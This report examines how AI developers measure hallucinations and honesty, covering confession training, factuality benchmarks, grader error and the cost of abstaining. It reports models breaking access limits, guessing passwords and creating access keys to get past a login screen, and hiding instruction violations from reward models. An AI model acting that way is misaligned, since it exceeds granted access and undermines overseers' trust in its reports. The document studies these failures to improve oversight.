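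OpenAI's method relies on the assumption that an honest account, backed by evidence from the answer, is easier to write than a false account that fits the same evidence. The reward model therefore doesn't need labels showing in advance whether the answer broke a rule. If developers had reliable labels of this kind, they could penalise the violation directly.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke cheating, rule-breaking and hallucinations. Each result fell into one of four groups.

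| | Report admits a failure | Report claims compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Answer broke an instruction | True positive | False negative |
| Answer followed instructions | False positive | True negative |

Across the tests, the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in an average of 4.4% of trials (false negatives). The share of violations that went unreported is larger, because the model didn't break an instruction in every trial. For example, 4.4% of 1,000 trials is 44 hidden violations. If the model had broken instructions in 500 of those trials, it would have admitted 91% of its violations, but if it had done so in only 100, it would have admitted 56%.

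OpenAI also trained a model with rewards from a weaker model that was easy to fool. During training, the weaker model rated the main answers more highly, while a stronger evaluator found that they were getting worse. The confessions still became more accurate, and the trained model eventually admitted nearly all its violations. In this experiment, admitting the trick was an easier way to earn the reward for confessions than inventing another trick.

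### Where confessions fail

A confession doesn't correct the answer or stop the model from acting. If an agent has already deleted a file, an honest report comes too late to prevent the loss. OpenAI presents the method as a way to find failures during training and use, so developers still have to act on the reports.

In OpenAI's tests, confessions missed violations mostly because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake. Confessions are therefore of limited use against wrong facts. If a model has learned the wrong birthday for someone and does not detect the error, its confession can at most report that the answer was uncertain.

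The assumption that honesty is the easiest way to earn the reward may also hold less often as models improve. Checking a report that claims there were no problems can be as hard as checking the original answer. A capable model could learn to admit a small fault and leave out a serious one that the reward model can't detect. OpenAI's weak-judge experiment is encouraging here, but it was one small experiment, and the company says the work isn't definitive proof.

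OpenAI also found that confessions worked when the model answered without writing out reasoning first, so the method may help when a monitor has no reasoning to read. The company said it planned to train confessions at a larger scale and combine them with other checks. The 2025 results came from a research version of GPT-5 Thinking, so they aren't evidence that the model in ChatGPT wrote confessions.

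### What training rewards

Training tasks can teach a model not to report a missing input. While training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that a small share of its computer-use tasks opened on a login screen without giving the model a username or password. The model sometimes earned a higher reward by guessing common passwords such as "admin123", when it should have reported that it couldn't log in. In more extreme cases, it created new access keys to get past the screen.

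Anthropic then tested released Claude models on different tasks with the same obstacle. Every model tried to guess the login details in every trial, and Mythos 5.1 also tried more serious ways around the restrictions in about 20% of trials. Relying on a single honesty score is therefore risky, since the same model had become less likely to invent inputs or falsely claim to have finished its work.

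A wider review found that about half of the computer-use training environments rewarded such shortcuts or made them possible. Anthropic temporarily removed these environments from future training runs and added others designed to discourage cheating. The changes came too late to affect Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had tested the original tasks with older models that didn't find the shortcuts, so a task that seems safe with one model may need to be checked again with the next model.

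Anthropic says its later training stages aim to make Claude follow its constitution, but it doesn't say which rewards made Claude less likely to invent missing inputs or falsely report that it had completed work.

OpenAI gives a similarly broad account for Astra. It trained the model on many examples of how the *Model Spec* applies to realistic situations, and it penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in other training tasks. OpenAI credits improvements throughout training, from the choice of pretraining data to the grading of answers, but doesn't say which change made Astra more likely to admit that its search tool was broken.

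## What developers report for their current models, and how they test it

Developers disclose more about how often their models make mistakes than about the training that reduced them. OpenAI and Anthropic publish results from factuality tests in their system cards, and Google runs leaderboards that cover its competitors' models as well as its own. To interpret a percentage from any of these, readers need to know where the questions came from, whether the model could search, who marked the answers, and what the developer divided the errors by.

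### PersonQA and the errors of o3

In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its newest reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, made more factual errors than its first, o1, on PersonQA, an in-house set of questions about people. According to PC Gamer's *ChatGPT's hallucination problem is getting worse according to OpenAI's own tests*, o3 gave false answers to 33% of all questions, more than twice o1's error rate. The rate for o4-mini was 48%.

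Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s leading models keep making things up* quotes OpenAI's explanation that o3 "tends to make more claims overall" and so gets more right and more wrong. Suppose an older model attempts 60 of 100 questions and gets 45 right and 15 wrong, while a newer one attempts 90 and gets 60 right and 30 wrong. The newer model answers more questions correctly, but its error rate across all 100 questions is 30%, double the older model's 15%. OpenAI wrote that it needed more research to understand the cause.

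OpenAI's Gaby Raila disputed the common conclusion that reasoning itself makes models hallucinate. PC Gamer quotes her as saying that hallucinations "are not inherently more prevalent in reasoning models", and later results support her. GPT-5-thinking, which replaced o3 in August 2025, also reasons before it answers, but it made far fewer errors than o3 in OpenAI's next set of tests.

### Claims in ordinary ChatGPT conversations

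For GPT-5, OpenAI also measured errors on a sample of real ChatGPT traffic with browsing on, because most people don't use ChatGPT to answer quiz questions about people they don't know with search turned off. Users wrote the prompts, so OpenAI could not make them easier or harder. The first three columns below come from OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, and the last is derived from them.

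| Model | Claims that were wrong | Responses with a major error | Correct claims per response | Wrong claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 | 0.3 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| GPT-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 | 0.6 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 | 1.0 |

GPT-5-thinking's share of wrong claims was 65% lower than o3's, and 78% fewer of its responses had a major error. Its responses still contained about seven correct claims each, so the improvement didn't come from saying much less. GPT-5-main, which replaced GPT-4o, improved less and gave about 13% fewer correct claims per response, so some of its improvement may come from shorter answers.

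About 4.5% of GPT-5-thinking's claims were wrong, and 4.8% of its responses contained a major wrong claim. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because a typical response contained about 7.5 claims. If the errors were independent, about 29% of responses would contain at least one wrong claim. Most of the errors must therefore have been minor, or several must have occurred in the same response. The second percentage also depends heavily on what the grader considers major.

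On this test, which used ordinary questions with browsing on, o3 was about as accurate as GPT-4o, the model most people were using at the time. On PersonQA, by contrast, o3 had done much worse than o1.

OpenAI reported the same two measures for GPT-5.2. According to the news site Aigazine, the company used thousands of prompts designed to resemble ChatGPT conversations, and a model with web access graded the answers. GPT-5.2 Thinking got 0.8% of its claims wrong and made a major error in 5.8% of its responses. The figures were 1.5% and 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, and 1.1% and 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking, so GPT-5.1 was slightly worse than its predecessor on both measures.

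GPT-5 Thinking appears in both sets of results, with different figures. Its share of wrong claims fell from 4.5% to 1.1%, while its share of responses with a major error rose from 4.8% to 7.3%. A change in the model is unlikely to have moved the two in opposite directions, so the prompts, the grader or the definition of a major error probably changed. It is therefore unclear how much of the sixteenfold difference between GPT-4o's 12.9% and GPT-5.2's 0.8% comes from the change in the test.

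### Conversations that users flagged as wrong

As error rates on ordinary prompts fall, a test needs more prompts to tell two models apart. OpenAI now uses a harder set, drawn from conversations in which users of its earlier models flagged ChatGPT answers as containing factual errors. It removes identifying details from these conversations and has new models answer them. OpenAI was already using this test for GPT-5.6 in July 2026, and its *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes the test for GPT-6.1 Terra, which the company released on October 26.

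The test measures how often the new model's response contains any factual error and how often it repeats the error a user flagged in an earlier answer. If the flagged answer gave the wrong year for a treaty, a different wrong year or the wrong city would count only toward the first measure. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer errors than GPT-5.6 Sol and was much less likely to repeat the flagged ones. The gains were largest at the settings that allow the model very little time to reason.

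OpenAI warns that the error rates on this set are much higher than in everyday use. Suppose, for example, that 90% of users' questions are easy and a model gets 2% of them wrong, while the other 10% are hard and it gets 40% wrong. Its everyday error rate is 5.8%. If users flag every error, 69% of the flagged conversations will contain hard questions, so the same model will get about 28% of the flagged conversations wrong when it answers them again.

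The set can also exaggerate improvements. Suppose a new model halves the error rate on hard questions and does no better on easy ones. Its error rate on the flagged conversations falls by half, from 28% to 14%, but its everyday error rate falls by only a third, from 5.8% to 3.8%.

Users flag only the errors they notice. They may catch a wrong release date for a film they have seen, but they are much less likely to catch an invented detail in a subject they know nothing about. The set therefore probably contains too few of the errors that readers believe, which do the most damage.

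For coding, OpenAI uses a more ordinary sample, replaying tasks that its employees gave to Codex, its coding agent. Another model then labels misbehaviour in the new model's work. Across 50,319 of these tasks, GPT-6 Sol received low-severity flags on 14.8%, compared with 19.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Concealed uncertainty was one of the three kinds of misbehaviour that fell most. The flags also cover many other faults, so 14.8% is not the rate of concealed uncertainty.

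Replayed tasks have their own weakness, since the model may recognise them as tests. On the shared tasks, OpenAI found signs of this in the written reasoning of GPT-5.6 Sol in 2.6% of cases, GPT-6 Sol in 4.8% and GPT-6 Astra in 8.8%, compared with 0.75% in the original traffic. When OpenAI excluded every task on which any of the three models showed such signs, GPT-6 Sol's advantage in serious flags was almost unchanged. OpenAI did not run this check on its factual tests.

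### Astra's 4.2% and Terra's 16.7%

The most widely repeated figure for Astra comes from a table in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. The row labelled "Internal hallucination benchmark" gives 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. InfoQ (2026) reported these as hallucination rates, but the announcement doesn't describe the benchmark's questions or explain what counts as a hallucination.

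The hallucination row may measure whether a model misrepresents its own capabilities, rather than whether it gets facts about the world wrong. It is in the table of alignment results, among tests of whether a model stays within its restrictions. The text nearby describes an evaluation in which Astra was three times less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities, which is close to the ratio of the row's two figures (12.2 / 4.2 = 2.9). If this is the same test, a hallucination here would be a claim such as having saved a file when the model has no access to files.

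GPT-6.1 Terra belongs to the second cheapest of OpenAI's four classes of model, which are Luna, Terra, Sol and Astra. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) compares its error rates with those of GPT-5.6 Terra, the model it replaced, on an internal benchmark of prompts that tend to induce errors. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.1 Terra* also uses GPT-5.6 Terra as its baseline.

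| Reasoning effort | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-6.1 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 53.6% | 16.7% |
| Maximum | about 22% | 4.3% |

The Geek's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.1 Terra*, a Russian news report, gives the same figures and adds that, according to OpenAI, the 4.3% nearly matches the scores of Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. A score of 4.2% for Astra would fit that description. OpenAI's announcement lists Terra's improvement under factuality, so the row in Astra's table may be a factual test after all. The evidence doesn't settle this, and until OpenAI describes the benchmark, we can't say that 4.2% of Astra's statements are false.

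The test prompts were chosen because they cause errors, so Terra's 16.7% error rate doesn't mean that it gets one in six everyday questions wrong. InfoCity's *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.1 Terra* (2026) reports that OpenAI stresses that the result is specific to the benchmark and may differ in everyday conversations. The test does show a large improvement between the two versions, because the newer model made fewer errors at low effort than the older one did at maximum effort.

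It also shows how much the effort setting matters. GPT-6.1 Terra made about four times as many errors at low effort as at maximum, a larger gap than the one between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in Astra's table. More effort takes longer and uses more tokens, which developers pay for, so a business that uses Terra to process thousands of invoices has a reason to choose a low setting. But Astra's table gives each model's best score at any effort, so a customer who chooses a cheaper setting may get results closer to the low-effort ones.

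### Anthropic's closed-book and multilingual tests

Anthropic tests stored knowledge by asking factual questions without search and marking each answer correct, incorrect or unsure. With these three categories, a reader can calculate more than a single hallucination rate. On 100Q-Hard, a question set Anthropic wrote, Claude Mythos Preview was wrong on 27% of all questions and about 31% of those it attempted. Of the responses not marked correct, 68% were incorrect and 32% were unsure.

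Anthropic also uses tests that other organisations wrote. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, Mythos Preview answered 70.2% of questions correctly on SimpleQA Verified, which Google derived from OpenAI's SimpleQA, and 70.8% on AA-Omniscience, which covers 42 economically important fields. These percentages don't distinguish wrong answers from admissions of ignorance.

For the multilingual test, Anthropic used Google's ECLeKTic dataset, which covers 12 languages. The questions come from Wikipedia articles that existed in only one language when Google collected them. Suppose only the Polish Wikipedia has an article on a certain village festival. A model pretrained on that article may still be unable to answer a question in Korean about the festival. The test measures whether a model can use knowledge learned in one language to answer questions in another, and whether it declines to answer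 when it can't.

Mythos Preview gave wrong answers to 12.1% of these questions, the lowest rate among the Claude models in the comparison, partly because it tended to say when it was unsure. That is the right behaviour for a model that lacks a fact, but the error rate doesn't show how often it declined questions it could have answered. The rate is also less than half its error rate on 100Q-Hard, but that gap reflects differences between the two sets of questions more than differences between languages.

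Anthropic's later models haven't improved steadily on such tests, since Sonnet 5 answered far fewer closed-book questions correctly than the larger Mythos 5. Mythos Preview predates Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, so its scores don't describe the models Anthropic sells now.

### Google's tests

Google has written many of the tests that its competitors report results on. One is SimpleQA Verified, a smaller version of OpenAI's SimpleQA with checked reference answers. Checking matters because a model that answers correctly loses credit when the reference answer is wrong.

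The FACTS suite is broader and has four parts. FACTS Grounding tests whether a model can answer from a supplied document, and the others test short answers from memory, answers that need search, and answers to questions about images. Google averages the four into a single score, which doesn't show what kinds of errors a model makes. A model that scores 90% from memory and 50% on the other three parts gets the same average as one that scores 60% on all four. The second is the better choice for summarising contracts, but the first is better for answering trivia questions without search.

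Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0% on the grounding part. Some of the remaining 31% of responses failed for being unhelpful and some because the judges made mistakes, so 31% isn't the model's hallucination rate.

### The figures side by side

The table gives recent results from the three companies. "Unclear" means that the published description doesn't settle the point.

| Model | Questions | Search | What the figure counts | Result |
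|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | OpenAI's error-inducing prompts | Unclear | Prompts answered with an error | 16.7% at low effort, 4.3% at maximum |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's internal hallucination benchmark | Unclear | Unclear | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Prompts resembling ChatGPT conversations | Unclear | Claims that were wrong | 0.8% |
| GPT-5-thinking | Real ChatGPT conversations | On | Claims that were wrong | 4.5% |
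| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's 100Q-Hard | Off | Questions answered wrongly | 27% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Google's ECLeKTic, in 12 languages | Off | Questions answered wrongly | 12.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Google's SimpleQA Verified | Off | Questions answered correctly | 70.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | FACTS Grounding | Off, document supplied | Answers that passed the judges | 69.0% |

The results in these rows can't be used to rank the models, because the developers tested them differently. For instance, the 27% for Mythos Preview and the 4.5% for GPT-5-thinking don't show that Claude makes six times as many errors. Anthropic chose difficult questions, turned search off and counted whole answers. OpenAI used whatever users had asked, left search on and counted single claims, most of which are easier to get right than the one fact needed to answer a hard question.

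The results for a single model show how much these conditions matter. Playtech's *Noul ChatGPT-5 halucinează mai puțin decât versiunile anterioare*, a Romanian news report, gives GPT-5 with reasoning a hallucination rate of 4.5% with internet access and 40% without it, and attributes the difference to internet access. But in OpenAI's tests of long answers, GPT-5-thinking got only 1.1% to 3.7% of its claims wrong with search off. The 40% must come from much harder questions or from counting something other than wrong claims. Published error rates for this model range from 0.7% to 40%, a wider range than the gap between any two companies in the table.

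A buyer can still learn from the row whose test conditions most resemble the intended use. That row might be grounding for a law firm that supplies its own documents, or the multilingual test for a company whose customers ask questions in Korean. Comparing an older and a newer model in the same row of the same system card is also reasonable, since the developer ran both under similar conditions.

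### Errors by the grader

A model usually marks the answers, and its mistakes matter most when errors are rare. If the grader makes mistakes at constant rates, then

measured rate = true rate × share of errors caught + (1 − true rate) × share of correct claims rejected

Suppose the grader catches 90% of false claims and wrongly rejects 1% of correct ones.

| True error rate | Measured error rate |
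|---|---|
| 50% | 45.5% |
| 25% | 23.3% |
| 1% | 1.9% |
| 0.5% | 1.4% |

When the true error rate falls from 50% to 25%, the measured rate also falls by about half. But when it falls from 1% to 0.5%, the measured rate falls by only about a quarter, because most of the errors the grader then counts are correct claims it marked wrong. This is a good reason to test with hard questions, although the error rates on them don't apply to everyday use.

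The formula also limits how often the grader behind GPT-5.2's 0.8% can have rejected correct claims. A grader that wrongly rejected 1% of them would have produced an error rate of about 1% even for a perfect model, so the actual grader must have rejected fewer. It may be very accurate, or it may flag only obvious errors, in which case it would miss others and the true error rate would be higher than 0.8%. Developers could help readers judge which is the case by publishing, with each error rate, how often people agreed with the grader on false claims and, separately, on true ones.

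Chance adds further uncertainty. A model that gets 1% of claims wrong will typically make between seven and 13 errors in a sample of 1,000, so two models with the same true error rate could easily score 0.7% and 1.3%.

### Private questions and changing versions

A developer that publishes its test questions lets others repeat the test, but later models may then learn the answers in training. For example, copies of SimpleQA's questions and answers have been online since 2024. Keeping the questions private prevents this, but then outsiders can't check the developer's results. Privacy also makes it hard for OpenAI to publish the conversations that users flagged. As a compromise, Google has published half of the FACTS Grounding tasks and keeps the rest private.

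A model's name can be misleading because it may cover more than one version. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update, distinguishes a July and an August version of GPT-5.6 Sol. ChatGPT's ordinary chats moved to the August version, while Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July one. According to a footnote in the Astra announcement, its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are for the version in Codex, ChatGPT Work and the programming interface, which differs slightly from the one in ordinary chats. The 12.2% is therefore not a result for the version that most people who chatted with GPT-5.6 Sol used.

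*OpenAI updates GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna* (van Weelie, 2026) reports that the August version makes about 68% fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5 Instant, by OpenAI's measurement. OpenAI measured the share of responses with at least one factual error. A response that used to contain five errors and now contains one still counts as a failure, so the number of errors may have fallen by more or less than 68%. The baseline is also a different model from any in the Astra table, so the two improvements can't be multiplied together.

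Scores can also change because the test changed. One of OpenAI's alignment tests checks whether a model tries to get around a blocked command. When OpenAI updated its alignment tests in September 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate on this one rose from 5% to 7.3%. If OpenAI had run only its new model on the updated test, readers couldn't have told how much of the difference in scores came from the model and how much from the test. OpenAI cautions against comparing scores across system cards because its graders, datasets and policies change over time.

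Outside checks are rare. OpenAI's announcement compares Astra with Claude and Gemini models on many tests of mathematics, science and coding, but it gives hallucination benchmark results only for OpenAI's models. Anthropic likewise runs 100Q-Hard on its own models. Independent testers can put the same questions to every developer's models, but only if they have access to the questions.

Developers can also make mistakes in running a test, which is another reason to want such checks. On September 22, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. The score on the professional version rose slightly, from 63.4 in the launch announcement to 64.7. HealthBench is public, so an outside group could have repeated the run and found the discrepancy, but nobody outside OpenAI could do that for the flagged conversations.

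## What truthfulness costs in accuracy, detail and helpfulness

A developer can lower a model's error rate by having it decline more questions, but it will also withhold some correct answers. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues measured this loss on four frontier models using the 4,326 questions in SimpleQA.

### Checking one answer against another

Each model answered every question twice, independently. It then received the question with both answers and judged whether the answers agreed. If they did, the system gave the first answer. Otherwise, it abstained.

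| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

Each error rate is the model's accuracy minus its net score, so it may be off by a point. The check removed about two-thirds of the errors for three of the models and a third for Claude, which declined about a third of the questions even without the check.

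For every 100 questions, the check removed seven of GPT-5's right answers and 30 of its wrong ones. This is worthwhile if a wrong answer does at least a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. For Gemini, the check removed ten right answers and 19 wrong ones, so a wrong answer has to do about half as much harm as a right answer does good. But accuracy fell for all four models, so a developer who looks only at accuracy has no reason to adopt the check.

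### Stating how answers will be scored

Kalai and colleagues then added the scoring rule to each question, which they call an open rubric. They told the models how much credit an abstention would earn, in amounts equivalent to a penalty of 0, 1, 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer. Under the threshold rule, a model facing a penalty of 3 should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

| Model | Penalty 0, no check | Penalty 0, with check | Penalty 1, no check | Penalty 1, with check |
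|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check now improved every model's average score at every penalty, including 3 and 9. It helps even at a penalty of 0 because, when the two answers differ, the model picks the better one instead of abstaining, which would earn nothing. At the higher penalties, the system abstains as before and gets credit for doing so.

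The result at a penalty of 0 therefore shows that a system can stop abstaining when the stated rule gives abstaining no value, not that abstaining has no downside. At a penalty of 1, the check had already raised all four scores without a stated rule (Gemini's went from 0.43 to 0.52). With the stated rule, one method wins under both kinds of scoring, so adopting it no longer lowers a developer's headline score.

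Stating the rule without the check also helped. At a penalty of 1, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22, slightly above the 0.21 it reached with the check alone. When Claude was told to guess, its accuracy rose from 37% to 46%, so it had been declining some questions it could get right.

However, the models followed the stricter rules badly. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by declining every question. At a penalty of 3, a score below zero means that fewer than 75% of the attempted answers were right, although the rule gave the models no reason to answer when their chance of being right was below 75%.

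Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that questions that don't state how sure a model should be before answering are closer to real use, because users rarely specify this. They suggest that tests with unstated penalties suited to each question could measure whether a model can judge how serious an error would be, though someone would first have to quantify the harm. The check also takes extra computation, because the model writes two answers and then compares them.

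### AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, runs an independent test of the same trade-off. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the test's original 6,000 questions, which cover areas such as law, health, business and software engineering. GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or removed those that were ambiguous or too easy.

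The models answer without search. They are told to give just the answer and that admitting ignorance is better than being wrong. Another model then marks each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, when a question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partially correct and 28.0 is incorrect.

The index is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, the same net score that Anthropic uses. The hallucination rate is wrong answers as a share of all replies not marked correct, including partially correct ones.

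When the test began, only three of 36 models scored above zero. Claude Opus 4.1 came first with 4.8, although it got 36% of the questions right and both GPT-5 and Grok 4 got 39%. GPT-5's hallucination rate was 81%, meaning it gave wrong answers to about half of all questions. A model that declined every question would have scored 0 and come fourth. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and suggest that a smaller penalty for errors, such as half a point, would reward useful models more.

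Among the openly available models, larger ones answered more questions correctly but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. This fits evidence from SimpleQA that knowledge and the tendency to guess can vary separately. The best model also varied by subject, with Claude Opus 4.1 leading in law and software engineering, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science.

### First in accuracy, third in net score

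In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting as the most accurate model tested, with 57% of questions answered correctly. But it came third on the index with a score of 20, behind Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (33) and Claude Opus 4.7 (26).

GPT-5.5's net score of 20 and accuracy of 57% mean that it answered about 37% of all questions wrongly. It failed to give the right answer to 43%, and it gave a wrong answer to about 86% of those, which is its hallucination rate. So it rarely declined when it didn't have the right answer. About 39% of the answers it attempted were wrong, if none was only partly right.

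Artificial Analysis reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 55% of questions correctly. It answered about 22% incorrectly. It gave two fewer right answers per 100 questions than GPT-5.5, but also 15 fewer wrong ones.

In an online discussion of the GPT-5.5 result, a commenter writing as a member of OpenAI's staff defended the model, saying that models take the test without search, although OpenAI trains them to use it in its products. The commenter added that a reply such as "I think it's X, but I'm not sure" earns no credit on the test. By the commenter's account, GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.4 better than GPT-5.2, on an internal OpenAI test built from ChatGPT prompts that had produced hallucinations before. The commenter also argued that anyone with an important question should check the answer even if a model is wrong only 1% of the time.

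The point about search is fair, because the test measures stored knowledge and most ChatGPT users have search available. The point about hedging is partly right, since asking for just the answer leaves little room for a hedge. But the grader's instructions count a reply as not attempted if it admits ignorance and then names two possible answers, and GPT-5.5 seldom replied that way. The internal test may well show a real improvement, but outsiders can't repeat it. People don't have time to check everything, and a model that declines the questions it can't answer helps them decide what to check.

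### Later models

In October 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the test with a 3,000-question version, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company removed questions that had become too easy, so most models score lower than before and results from the two versions aren't comparable.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page ranks Gemini 4 Carbon first on the new version with a net score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 was the most accurate, answering 68% of questions correctly. Carbon's hallucination rate was 11%. Readers can use these figures to make a rough estimate of what each model did with 100 questions.

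| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 |

(Carbon's figures add up to 101 because of rounding.) Fable gave about nine more right answers than Carbon and 17 more wrong ones. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, but it must have answered fewer than half the questions correctly, or its net score would have put it in the top three.

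These comparisons are between different models, so they can't show what either would lose by becoming more cautious. A comparison of successive OpenAI models comes closer. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, both at maximum effort, while accuracy rose by four points. If Sol got 55% of the questions right and Astra 59%, for example, wrong answers fell from about 41% of all questions to 21%. Astra therefore avoided some of Sol's errors without any loss of overall accuracy. But Astra also knew more, and a model that knows more can decline some questions it might have guessed correctly and still answer more questions correctly overall.

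Artificial Analysis now counts the test in its overall ranking of models, with a weight of 10% for accuracy and 5% for avoiding hallucinations. A model can therefore do better in the ranking by declining a question it would have got wrong. Most of the benchmarks in Kalai and colleagues' survey don't reward this.

### More facts, more places to be wrong

A model's individual claims can become more accurate while its answers improve much less, if each answer also contains more claims. The newsletter writer karozieminski reports from OpenAI's system card that individual claims by GPT-5.5 were about 23% more likely to be right than GPT-5.4's, but whole responses were only 3% less likely to contain an error. The reported explanation is that GPT-5.5 put more facts into each response.

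If an older model makes ten independent claims per answer and gets 5% of them wrong, about 40% of its answers contain an error. If a newer model gets 3.9% of its claims wrong but makes 12 or 13 per answer, about 39% of its answers still contain one. The newer model is better for a reader who wants a thorough account, because its answers contain more true statements and a smaller share of false ones. It is barely better for someone who will copy the whole answer into a report without checking it.

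Rewards for factual accuracy can instead make answers shorter, as the experiments with reinforcement learning showed. Neither longer nor shorter answers suit every user, so a developer who reports only errors per claim or only errors per answer leaves out something users care about.

### What people do when a model expresses doubt

Hedging keeps the information in the answer, but it helps only if readers respond to it. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people had less confidence in the system and agreed with it less often, and their own answers were more accurate. Accuracy seems to have improved because people accepted fewer of the system's wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases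 such as "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that could have been due to chance.

*What large language models know and what people think they know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2025) found that people overestimated how often a model was right when they read its ordinary explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the wording to match the model's own confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

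People trust a system somewhat less when it expresses doubt, and at least part of the trust it loses was unjustified. Hedging also helps only if it appears mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong. If a model puts "I'm not sure" in front of everything, readers can't tell which answers to check and may reject good ones. Neither experiment can show whether people would have gone back to the more hesitant system the following week.

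### Would abstention drive users away?

In *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* (2025), Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield argues that users accustomed to confident answers would soon abandon ChatGPT if it answered "I don't know" to 30% of questions. He also points out that estimating confidence takes extra computation, which is expensive for a service with so many users. He thinks the expense makes sense for uses such as medicine or finance, where mistakes are expensive, but not for consumer chatbots.

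The incentive he describes is real. People who rate answers often prefer confident ones, and a company that is alone in adopting a stricter threshold may lose users to a rival whose model guesses. But 30% looks much too high for ordinary use. In OpenAI's sample of real ChatGPT conversations with search on, 4.8% of GPT-5-thinking's responses contained a major error. A check that caught all of these and wrongly blocked three good responses for each bad one would still decline only about 19% of responses. The check that Kalai and colleagues tried on GPT-5 removed about four wrong answers for every right one, although it would probably block more right answers for each wrong one where errors are rarer.

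A chatbot can still help when it declines to answer a question outright. It can search, ask which of two people the user means, give the part of the answer it has high confidence in, or offer a guess with a warning. Each takes more of the user's time than a confident answer, but less than finding out later that the confident answer was false.

Companies already sell models that often decline to answer. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined about half of the SimpleQA questions, and Gemini 4 Carbon failed to give a full answer to more than a third of the questions on the AA-Omniscience test. These releases don't show that users like the behaviour, since few people ask a chatbot questions this obscure. The best evidence would be a trial in which a company gave users the same model with different thresholds for declining and recorded who stopped using it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are not known to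 have published one.

### Different thresholds for different uses

The threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the benefit of a right one. Getting a film's release year wrong usually does little harm, so a penalty of 0.25 might be fair, and the model should then answer if it is more than 20% sure. For a drug dose, a penalty of 9 is arguably too low, and even with that penalty the model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure.

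The two models whose results contrast most on the new AA-Omniscience test show how much this matters. The table shows scores for their answers, per 100 questions.

| Penalty for an error | Threshold | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 68 | 59 |
| 0.25 | 20% | 63 | 57 |
| 1 | 50% | 46 | 54 |
| 9 | 90% | −130 | 17 |

Fable is the better choice when errors do little harm, and Carbon is better when a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. Both models would probably behave differently if their prompts stated the penalty for a wrong answer, so the last row overstates how badly Fable would do in a product designed for careful use.

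Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* suggests that journalists may prefer a model that says "I don't know" to one that invents an answer. Claude 4 Sonnet declined 45% of the stored-knowledge questions in Google's benchmark, while GPT-5 declined 13%. GPT-5 correctly answered 55.7% of all the questions and 64.3% of those it attempted. A reporter who will check every fact anyway may still want the model that answers more often, because even a wrong guess can suggest where to look.

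A high threshold isn't always the safe choice in medicine either. The usual formula gives an abstention 0 points, as if declining did no harm. If it costs the user d points and an error costs L, the model should answer when

p > (L − d)/(1 + L)

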